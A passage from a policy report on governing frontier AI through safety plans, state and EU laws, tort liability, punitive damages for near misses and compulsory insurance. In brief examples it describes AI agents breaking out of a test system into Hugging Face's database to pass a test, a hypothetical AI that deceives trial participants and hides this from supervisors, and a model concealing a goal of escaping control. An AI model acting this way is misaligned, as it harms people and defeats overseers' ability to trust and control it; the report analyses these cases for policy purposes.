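No fire or explosion on a British platform has since killed nearly as many people. That is weak evidence for the safety case, because Britain had suffered only one such disaster in the two decades before. Leaks of oil and gas are a better measure, because they are more common and can start such fires. The number of larger leaks fell by roughly half in the early 2000s. But this was years after the new regulations, and by then the regulator had set a target for reducing leaks, which may explain much of the drop.

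Accepted plans did not guarantee good maintenance either. Between 2004 and 2007, the regulator inspected nearly 100 installations and found that many companies had let important safety equipment deteriorate. In 2003, a gas leak killed two men on Shell's Brent Bravo platform, where workers had put a temporary patch on a leaking pipe. Shell pleaded guilty to safety offences and paid a £900,000 fine.

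Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that the method can lead to mistakes, because people who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and may overlook evidence that it isn't. One example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military patrol plane. In 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. They missed the danger that leaking fuel could reach a hot pipe. The manufacturer had written the safety case, a consultancy had endorsed it, and the Ministry of Defence had accepted it.

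The offshore system gives companies a strong reason to satisfy the regulator. Whether this makes platforms safer depends on what the regulator demands and how often it inspects them. An AI regulator would have a harder job, because engineers understand how gas burns much better than they understand why an AI model behaves as it does.

### What happened when US states required pollution plans

The effect of mandatory planning is easier to measure for pollution, because US factories must report their releases of many toxic chemicals every year. Massachusetts credited its planning law with helping to cut toxic emissions by 87 percent between 1990 and 1999. But Coglianese and Lazer note that many other New England states without such programmes also had unusually large falls in emissions.

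Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, addressed this problem by comparing just over 31,000 manufacturing plants across the country, some of them in fourteen states that had adopted planning laws. After adoption, releases in those states fell faster than releases at similar plants elsewhere, by about 30 percent. Plants under the laws were also more likely to report changes that prevented pollution at its source.

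The effect faded after about six years. One likely explanation is that planning helped companies find cheap improvements, and they gradually ran out of them. Some of the fall in reported releases may also not have been real, since a plant that cuts its use of a chemical to just below the reporting threshold no longer has to report its releases.

The study is good evidence that requiring a plan can change what companies do, even when the law sets no specific target. The same requirement would probably achieve less in AI, because a factory saves money on solvent when it wastes less, but a developer gets no comparable saving from making its model less useful to terrorists.

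### What the AI laws require and punish

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first US state law written specifically for frontier AI safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The law requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to write, follow and publish a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it will use, how it protects unreleased model weights and how it uses outside evaluators. It must also cover risks from models the company uses only internally. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

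No official has to approve the framework. An analysis for the California Legislature lists three failures that can bring a penalty: not publishing a required document, making a prohibited statement, and breaking one's own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* notes that the ban on misleading statements has an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A weak framework is not a violation, so a developer could legally publish a danger threshold so high that no model would reach it for years.

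New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to publish and follow their own frameworks. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would also have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban could have applied even to a company that faithfully followed its own plan, if the plan was poor. Legislators dropped the ban in later amendments, which brought the law closer to California's.

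Illinois's SB 315, also effective from the start of 2027, is similar but requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes it as the first state law to require such audits. An auditor can find that a company broke a commitment by comparing its conduct with its framework, but this comparison alone would not show that the commitment was too weak.

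The European Union goes further. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, describes how developers can comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but the Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks whether or not they sign. A signatory's plan must cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It must define risk levels in measurable terms and explain which are acceptable. The signatory must also send the plan and a report on each model to the EU's AI Office.

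A developer can release a model before the AI Office has accepted its plan, whereas the British regulator must accept a plan before a platform can operate. But the European Commission, which the Office is part of, can demand information, test the model, require stronger safeguards or order the model off the market. Since August 2026, it has also been able to fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer that followed a weak plan exactly could still owe a fine if it had left a serious risk unaddressed.

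### Why a vague plan can be the safest one for the company

If a law punishes companies for breaking their plans but not for writing weak ones, a company can protect itself by promising little. One developer might promise not to release a model until hired hackers have tried for 30 days to copy its weights and failed. Another might promise "security measures appropriate to the risk". The second developer could argue that almost anything it did kept its promise, whereas anyone could tell if the first had broken its own.

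Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the hackers succeed, and that fixing the problem and delaying the release would then cost $50 million. Keeping the specific promise would have an expected cost of $15 million. If the maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, the developer that made that promise would save money by breaking it, because its expected fine is only $300,000. If the government raised the fine to $100 million, the expected fine would be $30 million, and the developer would keep its promise. The developer that made the vague promise would pay nothing in either case.

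| Fine for breaking the plan | Expected cost of the specific promise | Expected cost of the vague promise |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $0.3 million | nothing |
| $100 million | $15 million | nothing |

Raising the fine makes specific promises more credible, but also gives companies a stronger reason not to make them. Coglianese and Lazer's calculation follows the same logic, except that the company avoids the obligation by not looking for problems. A company can also weaken a promise that has become expensive to keep. California requires companies to publish any material change to their frameworks, with a reason, within 30 days, but does not require the new version to be as strong as the old one.

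Companies do have some reasons to be specific in their safety plans. A clear promise can impress customers, help recruit safety researchers, and help a safety team win an argument with colleagues who want to release a model sooner. Breaking the promise would also embarrass the company, which may matter much more than a $1 million fine.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any law required one. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it was the first safety framework of its kind and that 11 other companies later adopted similar ones. The policy set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and described the safeguards each would require. If Anthropic could not put the safeguards in place in time, it would pause development and release. A footnote allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if competitors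 were about to reach the same thresholds without equivalent protections.

In February 2026, the company removed the promise to pause. It also stopped promising to protect future models against theft by foreign governments, and instead recommends such protection for the whole industry. It kept its existing safeguards and promised to maintain them for models that could help make chemical or biological weapons. It added a public list of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments, and a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

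One reason Anthropic (2026) gave was that its tests had not shown clearly whether models had crossed the thresholds. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that it was high. Another reason was that the US government had done less about AI safety than the company had hoped. Anthropic also said that some of the planned safeguards might be impossible for one company to provide, citing a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that nobody could yet protect model weights against the most capable foreign intelligence services. The company said it could have defined the future safeguards loosely enough to make compliance easy, but that this would have defeated the purpose of the policy.

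Competition mattered too. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, less careful companies would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It also thought the old policy had given it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because that would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Coglianese and Lazer had predicted in 2003 that companies would have a reason to avoid finding problems they would then have to act on.

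Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They think it is better to be honest about constraints than to leave in place a promise the company would not have kept, and they value the new reports. They still worry that the company is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that others will use its decision as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Breaking a public promise to pause would have drawn much more attention than publishing a report explaining why the company had gone ahead.

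The episode suggests that competition can weaken a specific promise even when no law punishes a breach. Fear of a fine does not seem to have caused the change, because the policy was voluntary and Anthropic uses a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its legal duties. With separate documents, a company can also advertise ambitious goals in one and accept narrower obligations in the other.

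### How fast was AI accelerating Anthropic's research?

The risk reports soon led to disagreement also. In its public report of August 2026, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. The estimate mattered because Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for faster research, which could bring dangerous abilities sooner and leave less time to prepare for them. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that a model crosses the threshold when the company observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI's contribution is a plausible cause.

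METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, read a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how it differed from the public version. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

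METR also made its own estimate for October, and most of its team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They attributed roughly 80 percent of the increase to AI. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded that Anthropic had crossed its threshold. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, citing its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress.

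Given this much uncertainty, the August wording does not prove that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone. The company's best estimate was below two. But readers of the public report could not tell how close to two the estimate was, or that the company thought it might be wrong. California's ban on misleading statements probably would not cover wording like this, because it has an exception for statements made in good faith.

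The disagreement became public because Anthropic gave METR internal data and let it publish its conclusions. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could speed up other developers. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of the policy, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. Outsiders had to trust METR's judgment about that evidence, though they could see where Anthropic had removed something important.

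### Making a plan worth following

A minimum standard for safety plans would make it harder for developers to satisfy the law with a vague one. US environmental rules vary in how much detail they require. Massachusetts asks factories for a "good faith and reasonable effort" to find ways of using fewer toxic chemicals, while federal rules on chemical accidents require written instructions for eight situations, including emergency shutdown and restarting afterwards. An AI law could similarly require every plan to name the tests for each major danger, the results that would stop a release, and the person with the authority to stop it. It could also set a few outcomes that every developer must achieve, such as resisting a specified attack on its model weights.

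Too much detail in the requirements for safety plans would bring back the problems of fixed rules. Coglianese and Lazer describe a compromise in which the law sets general requirements and the regulator publishes more specific guidance. Companies can use another method if they show that it works equally well. The regulator could update its guidance as tests improve, without waiting for legislators. However, companies may come to treat the guidance as compulsory and stop looking for better methods.

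Someone also needs the power to reject a plan that meets the formal requirements but would not work. Approving plans in advance was impractical for more than 25,000 US workplaces with dangerous chemicals, but it is feasible for a handful of AI developers. Developers would have a strong reason to satisfy the regulator, because they could lose sales with each week of delay. But an inexpert regulator could hold up a useful model over a trivial fault or approve a dangerous one. A government could begin by approving each developer's overall plan and requiring separate approval only for models that cross an agreed danger threshold. Officials could order changes to other models after release.

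Outside auditors could supply some of the missing expertise if the law required them to judge the plan as well as the company's compliance with it. They would also need to compare what the company tells the public with what it knows internally, as METR did. Coglianese and Lazer warn that auditors may be lenient with the companies that hire them. Companies may also control what auditors publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed any part of it, although it removed nothing. A law could give auditors the right to publish their conclusions and require them to send the confidential evidence to the regulator, who could check it without revealing the company's methods to its rivals.

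## Liability for harm and for near misses

A regulator or auditor has to judge a safety plan before anyone knows whether it works. Liability avoids that judgment, because the developer chooses its own precautions and pays for the harm if they fail. Tort law, which lets people sue over harms other than breach of contract, already applies to AI companies. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that a developer owes a duty of reasonable care to everyone its work foreseeably puts at risk, including people who have never used its products.

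A developer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to spend money preventing them. Suppose a planned release has a 2 percent chance of doing $500 million of damage to outsiders, and a month of extra testing would halve that chance at a cost of $3 million. Without liability, the developer would spend $3 million and get nothing back. If it expects to pay for the damage, the testing saves it $5 million on average, so it will test. But if victims win only half of their lawsuits, the average saving falls to $2.5 million and the developer will skip the testing.

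### What a court must find

Under negligence law, the victim must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. Courts treat a breach of a safety law or an industry standard as strong evidence of carelessness. But following common practice does not always protect a company. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugs had none either, but the court still found a breach of duty because a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo.

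Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, has made the most detailed case for using liability against AI catastrophes. Courts usually ask narrow questions about care. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the example of a driver who runs someone over in a large car. The court will ask whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the danger to other people. A court would similarly ask whether an AI developer had run the standard tests, but probably not whether it should have released a model that nobody understood.

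Under strict liability, the victim only has to show that the activity caused the harm and that the harm came from the danger the law is concerned with. US courts apply this rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. To decide whether an activity qualifies, they consider how large the risk is, whether reasonable care can remove it, how common the activity is and how much it benefits society.

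Strict liability and negligence both reward a developer for running standard tests, but only strict liability rewards it for developing precautions that no court would think to demand. Suppose a $40 million research project has a one in four chance of finding a method that would reduce a developer's expected harm to outsiders by $400 million. Under strict liability, the project would save the developer $100 million on average, for a net gain of $60 million. Under negligence, a developer that already takes reasonable care owes nothing for accidents, so the discovery would save it nothing. It might also lose money, because once the method existed, a court could expect the developer to use it.

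Strict liability also gives developers a reason to delay risky releases. In the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil said that if releasing a model carried a one in a million chance of human extinction, he would want the developer to wait six months for better tools to understand it. Under a negligence rule, a victim would have to prove that releasing the model on schedule was careless, which would be very hard.

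Shavell found that negligence gives a company unable to pay for a disaster more reason to take care than strict liability does. Neither rule stops rivals from copying safety research, so Weil would support that research with prizes and subsidies.

### Charging for the catastrophe that was risked

Neither rule can make a company pay in full for a catastrophe whose damages exceed its assets. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes making developers pay for such risks earlier. When an AI system causes a smaller accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages, on top of compensation, to cover the larger harm the developer risked.

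His main example is an AI system that runs a trial of a dangerous new drug. It cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into joining and hides this from its human supervisors. Some participants become seriously ill and sue. The harm is limited, but the company has learned that its system will deceive people to reach a goal. A system with more ambitious goals might have behaved well until it could do much more damage.

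The size of the award depends on how likely the smaller accident was. Suppose a release carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe that would do $10 trillion of harm nobody could compensate. The expected harm is $1 billion, which is what the developer should expect to pay. If the release also has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a smaller accident that reveals the danger, the developer will escape payment 99 times in 100. The award in the remaining case must therefore be 100 times as large:

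award = (1/10,000 × $10 trillion) ÷ 1/100 = $100 billion

Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024) gives a more general formula for the share S of punitive damages that goes to one victim:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm from catastrophes that nobody could compensate, which is $1 billion here. CP is the victim's own compensation, and CT is all the compensable harm the developer should have expected to cause. If one victim suffers $10 million of harm in an accident that had a 1 in 100 chance of happening, CT is $100,000 and CP / CT is 100. The victim receives $100 billion if the last factor is 1.

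That last factor directs the money to accidents that share a cause with the catastrophe. EP measures how far precautions against this victim's injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. It is 1 if halving the expected injury would halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if it would reduce that risk by only a tenth. EA is the average EP across all the compensable harm. EP would be high for a system that deceived trial participants, and probably low for a chatbot that misread a decimal point in a prescription.

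In the drug trial example in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil supposes that 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, and that the AI system had a 0.2 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm from the catastrophe is $2 billion, so he awards each participant $20 million in punitive damages. This calculation omits the probability of the smaller accident, so the award is enough only if that accident was certain to happen. If it had a 1 in 100 chance, the developer would have expected to pay $20 million for a $2 billion risk, and the punitive damages should have totaled $200 billion.

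### Why such awards would be hard to set and collect

A jury would need to know the chance of a catastrophe that did not happen. Weil suggests testing the model for each route to disaster that experts can think of. One set of tests would assess whether the model could follow the route, and another whether it would. Adding up the expected harm from these routes gives a minimum, since experts will not think of every route. The jury would have to judge the risk as a reasonable developer would have seen it at release.

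Experts for the two sides could easily disagree about the chance of catastrophe by a factor of a hundred. If it was 1 in a million instead of 1 in 10,000, the right award in the first example is $1 billion instead of $100 billion. Weil replies that regulators also have to estimate risks, and must do so before an accident has shown how the system fails. But a regulator can often manage with a rougher estimate. For example, requiring two employees to approve any copying of model weights is probably worthwhile at either level of risk.

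Weil is not very worried about erratic juries, because a company responds to the average award it expects. This reasoning holds only for awards the company can pay. If a jury is equally likely to award $10 billion or $190 billion, the average is $100 billion. A company worth $100 billion would expect to lose only $55 billion, because it could not pay the rest of the larger award.

It may also be hard to show that an accident was related to catastrophic risk. In 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test system and into the database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to pass the test. If Hugging Face sued, its expert could argue that agents which attacked a real company to pass a test might do far worse for a bigger goal. OpenAI's expert could reply that the agents were only trying to pass, and that the failure was easy to fix.

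Existing law on punitive damages is a further barrier. Courts award them only for malicious or reckless conduct, so a developer that was merely careless would not have to pay them. In 2003, the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and Weil's award in the drug trial is 200 times the compensation.

In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil writes that courts have never based punitive damages on risks that did not materialise. The Supreme Court came fairly close in 1993, when it upheld a $10 million punitive award against a company that had caused only $19,000 of damage, partly because the company's scheme could have cost the victim millions if it had worked. That company had acted in bad faith, however. A legislature could allow such awards without requiring malice or recklessness, but an ordinary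 law could not remove a constitutional limit on their size.

Even if the law changed, the proposal would work only if revealing accidents were much more common than catastrophes. In this table, the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe stays at 1 in 10,000, while the chance of a revealing accident varies.

| Chance of a revealing accident | Revealing accidents per catastrophe | Award needed |
|---|---|---|
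| 1 in 2 | 5,000 | $2 billion |
| 1 in 10 | 1,000 | $10 billion |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | $100 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | $1 trillion |

Weil said in the AXRP interview that insurance policies tend to cover at most around $10 billion. A company worth $800 billion might survive an award of $100 billion, but it could not pay $1 trillion.

Developers could also make revealing accidents rarer without making catastrophes rarer. Suppose a developer trained its model to avoid small deceptions, which halved the chance of a revealing accident to 1 in 200 but left the catastrophic risk unchanged. If juries still awarded $100 billion, the developer's expected payment would fall from $1 billion to $500 million. Weil's formula would double the award to $200 billion, but only if the jury knew that such accidents had become less likely. Even under the formula, a developer that prevented every revealing accident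 would pay nothing.

Some catastrophes may come without warning. A terrorist who used a model to design a weapon might succeed on the first attempt, and a model with the goal of escaping human control would have good reason to hide that goal until it could succeed. Weil accepts that his proposal would do little in such cases. If accidents that give warning turn out to be rare, he would consider requiring government approval before a model is released, as for new medicines.

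### What oil tankers show

On 24 March 1989, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran onto a reef in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Exxon spent about $2 billion on the clean-up and paid roughly $1 billion to settle claims by the federal and Alaskan governments. In 1994, a jury awarded fishermen and other residents $5 billion in punitive damages. Exxon appealed until 2008, when the Supreme Court reduced the award to $507.5 million, about the same as the compensatory damages. The Court's one-to-one limit on punitive damages applies to maritime cases of that kind, but the 19 years between the spill and the ruling show how long a rich company can delay paying them.

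Congress responded to the spill with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which combined liability with a fixed rule. The act made shipowners strictly liable for clean-up costs and damage, up to a limit. For large tankers, the limit rose from $150 to $1,200 per gross ton, or from $15 million to $120 million for a ship of 100,000 gross tons. The limit does not apply if the spill results from gross negligence, wilful misconduct or a breach of federal safety rules. States can also impose unlimited liability.

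The fixed rule required new tankers to have double hulls, so that a collision or grounding might break the outer hull without releasing oil. Older single-hull tankers had to leave US trade in stages between 1995 and 2015. In 2006, Congress connected the two parts of the law by raising the liability limit for large tankers to $3,000 a ton for single-hull ships but only $1,900 a ton for double-hull ships.

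Tanker spills in US waters fell sharply in the early 1990s, when most tankers still had single hulls, so the double-hull rule cannot explain much of that fall. A National Research Council committee that assessed the act in 1998 gave some of the credit to shipowners' greater awareness of what a spill could cost them, but also credited stricter inspections by governments and by the companies that hired the ships. The disaster itself would probably have made owners more careful even without the act.

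Worldwide data make it even harder to credit the act with reducing spills. According to the International Tanker Owners Pollution Federation, an industry body, large spills had already fallen from about 25 a year in the 1970s to about 9 a year in the 1980s, and they fell to about 3 a year in the 2000s.

Researchers can measure the effect of double hulls more directly, by comparing accidents. Yip, Talley and Jin found in 2011 that a double hull reduced spill size by an average of 62 percent in tanker accidents and 20 percent in barge accidents. No similar comparison exists for liability, because every tanker in US waters became subject to the new law at the same time. Accidents that owners avoided by taking care are also harder to measure than the oil spilled in accidents that happened.

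The double-hull rule was possible because engineers knew how to build a second hull and could predict roughly what it would do. AI regulators know of fewer precautions like that. Liability gives shipowners a reason to improve what the rule doesn't cover, such as training and navigation. But it can also encourage an oil company with billions to lose to avoid liability by hiring a ship from a small company that owns little else.

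### Objections to relying on courts

Van der Merwe and colleagues think tort law should supplement safety regulation but could not replace it. One reason is that lawsuits can take years or even decades, and most end in settlements from which other companies learn little about the law. A developer's managers may care little about a judgment ten years away if they think the race to build advanced AI will be over in two years.

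Weil replies that companies change their behaviour because they expect to pay, and that legislators could announce strict liability and punitive damages before any accident. This would make the law clearer, but companies would not pay any sooner. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that the prospect of a long and expensive lawsuit can itself make a company more careful.

Victims may also be unable to prove what caused their injury. Someone whose bank password is stolen may never learn that the thief used AI, let alone which model. Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove carelessness, but they would still have to identify the model and show that it contributed to the harm. Weil expects AI harms to be easier to trace than the effects of greenhouse gases. That seems right for an AI agent that breaks into a company's computers and leaves records behind, but less so for a weapon whose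 maker got advice from several chatbots.

When a user causes harm with a model, the user and the developer may both be to blame. Courts often excuse a company if it could not have foreseen how a customer would misuse its product. AI developers would struggle to claim that they could not foresee misuse for biological weapons or cyberattacks, because they have publicly warned of both. Some courts might still protect them, as some have protected gun manufacturers even when the misuse was foreseeable. In many US states, a victim can collect the full amount from any company that shares responsibility and leave the companies to divide the cost. This helps the victim, but a developer could end up paying for a customer's carelessness that it could not have prevented.

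Critics of strict liability also doubt the comparison of AI to dynamite and tigers. People have long agreed that those are dangerous, whereas no AI catastrophe has happened and experts disagree about how likely one is. AI may also be far more useful to society than keeping a tiger. Judges are reluctant to add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities, and they usually don't apply strict liability for such activities to manufacturers who have already sold the dangerous object. These are good reasons to doubt that courts will adopt strict liability for AI on their own.

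These are weaker reasons for a legislature to reject strict liability. The economic case for it depends on developers being able to find precautions that courts and regulators do not know about, not on AI resembling a tiger. Critics answer that high standards of care could also make developers cautious, and that a law could require the developer to prove it had been careful. Shifting the burden of proof would help victims who cannot see inside the company, but it would not reward the $40 million research project, because the developer could prove reasonable care without it.

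Strict liability could also discourage useful AI, since a developer would pay for all the harm but could not charge for all the benefits. Suppose a model would bring the developer $2 billion in profit and the rest of society $5 billion in benefits, but would be likely to cause $3 billion of harm. The developer would not release it, even though society as a whole would gain $4 billion. Weil would solve this by subsidising the benefits directly while keeping the developer liable for the harm, but a government may not know which models deserve the subsidy.

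Weil and his critics agree more than their conclusions suggest. He accepts that some fixed security rules may be necessary, because developers may be unable to protect their models from foreign governments' hackers. Van der Merwe and colleagues accept that courts can adapt to new technology faster than regulators and may be harder for the industry to influence. Liability is most promising for accidents that are large enough to matter to a developer but small enough for the developer to pay for, such as an AI-written computer worm that damages thousands of businesses.

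### The Trump administration prefers existing law

In 2026, senior officials in the Trump administration argued that liability made new AI safety rules unnecessary. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety was that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, 2026). He also accused AI companies of warning about extinction while asking the government for a "liability shield" (Pringle, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, 2026). He held OpenAI's management responsible for the Hugging Face break-in.

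David Sacks, who was the White House's AI adviser until March 2026 and now chairs the president's council of science advisers, takes a similar view. He objects to companies that ask for a government approval process in place of product liability (Constantin, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, 2026). President Trump has also rejected new safeguards, though he has said the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand. On October 9, a White House group called the Super Intelligence Force told companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, but did not specify the penalty for failing to do so.

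Sacks is right that government approval could weaken liability if the law exempted approved developers from it. But a legislature can easily keep both approval and liability by stating expressly that people can still sue, as Weil recommends for any new AI law. US courts usually treat obeying a safety rule as necessary but not sufficient to escape liability.

It is also unclear how much existing law covers. The main federal hacking law requires intent, which is difficult to prove when an AI agent acts on its own. Weil told Bloomberg that agents could do things that would be crimes for a person, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Eastland reports in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (2026) that few precedents establish how careful developers must be, or how to divide responsibility between a developer and the business that uses its model.

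Product liability, on which Sacks relies, has a similar problem. Van der Merwe and colleagues found that US courts had mostly not treated software as a product unless it was part of a physical object. This may be changing. According to the UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, a court allowed a product liability claim against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed.

Under existing law, a developer that takes the usual precautions can expect to avoid liability for most harm to outsiders. Developers also aren't liable for catastrophes they narrowly avoid. The administration's position therefore leaves them with little legal reason to do safety research beyond what is already standard.

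### Proposed and existing laws

Several proposals in Congress would clarify when developers are liable, but none has become law. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products, so people could sue over a defective design or a failure to warn. National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) explains that a business using the system could be liable for modifying or misusing it, but could ask the court to dismiss the case if the developer was available and solvent.

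Other proposals are closer to a negligence standard. The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March 2026, would require developers and the businesses that use their models to take care to prevent foreseeable harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that combines a similar duty with a power to stop releases, and would override state AI laws. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have proposed making developers liable if they fail to place reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. The liability would be criminal as well as civil, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026).

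Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, released in October 2026, would make developers pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. This would reward research that negligence liability does not.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has written a strict liability bill for legislators to adopt. Its *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) covers accidents that kill at least 100 people, seriously injure at least 500, significantly disrupt critical infrastructure or do at least $1 billion of property damage. Only frontier developers would be liable, and they could not use contracts to pass the cost to their customers. A developer that published its model's weights would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years. The bill applies only once a catastrophe happens, so a developer would not be liable for a near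 miss.

In early 2025, the European Union abandoned a proposed AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to sue over careless conduct. But its revised Product Liability Directive applies strict liability to standalone software, including AI, from 9 December 2026. Victims do not have to prove carelessness, though they must show that the product was defective and caused their injury. Courts can presume either when the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

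The directive covers injuries to individuals and damage to their property, but not businesses' losses. It lets a company escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states can remove this defence in some cases. Where the defence applies, a developer has less reason to fund research into dangers that science cannot yet detect, because discovering them could make the developer liable.

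## Compulsory insurance and financial guarantees

A developer that could never pay for a catastrophe has little reason to insure against one, because most of the loss would fall on the victims. Compulsory insurance makes the developer pay for some of that risk in advance, through a premium based on the insurer's estimate of how likely it is to cause harm. The insurer can also demand precautions, inspect the developer, refuse to cover it, or refuse to pay if the developer broke the terms of its policy. Unlike most auditors, an insurer loses its own money if it judges the risk badly.

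A government can get a similar effect with a bond, a sum of money it can claim if the company causes damage. The company either deposits the money itself or pays a bank or insurer to guarantee it. A bond keeps the company's own money at stake, but a developer that had to set aside $10 billion could not use it for anything else. Trout objects to minimum asset requirements because tying up money in this way brings struggling companies closer to going out of business, and companies that fear running out of money tend to spend less on safety.

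Insurance may also be easier to enforce than detailed safety rules. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, point out that a regulator only has to check that a company has a policy, which is much less work than checking that it has taken every precaution. Somebody still has to check the precautions, however, and AI insurers would need the same scarce experts as a regulator to do it, although they could probably pay them more.

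### Why the premium has to depend on the risk

A hypothetical developer worth $1 billion has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 billion of harm to outsiders, and could halve that chance by spending $30 million. Without insurance, the developer can lose only the $1 billion it owns. The precaution would reduce its expected loss from $10 million to $5 million, so it isn't worth the money to the developer.

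Now suppose the law requires the developer to insure the full $10 billion, and the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay out. The precaution reduces the premium from $100 million to $50 million, so the developer saves $20 million after paying for the precaution. If the insurer charged a flat $100 million, the developer would gain nothing by taking the precaution.

| Arrangement | Developer's expected cost without the precaution | Expected cost with it | Does the precaution pay? |
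|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $10 million | $35 million | No |
| Premium tied to risk | $100 million | $80 million | Yes |
| Flat premium | $100 million | $130 million | No |

Insurance with a flat premium can be worse than no insurance. If the precaution cost only $3 million, an uninsured developer would take it to protect its own $1 billion, but a developer paying a flat premium would not, because the insurer would bear the whole loss. Economists call this weaker motive to take care "moral hazard".

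The insurer can measure the risk imperfectly and still make the original precaution worthwhile for the developer, as long as the discount exceeds $30 million. But if the insurer noticed only half of the improvement, it would offer a discount of $25 million, and the developer would not take the precaution.

### Leaking fuel tanks

Gas stations in the American Midwest provide a real-world comparison of flat and risk-based premiums. Steel fuel tanks rust underground, and the leaks can poison drinking water. In the late 1980s, federal rules began requiring tank owners to show they could pay at least $1 million for a leak. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana helped them by setting up public funds to pay for clean-ups. Such funds typically charged a flat $100 a year for each tank, whether new or rusty.

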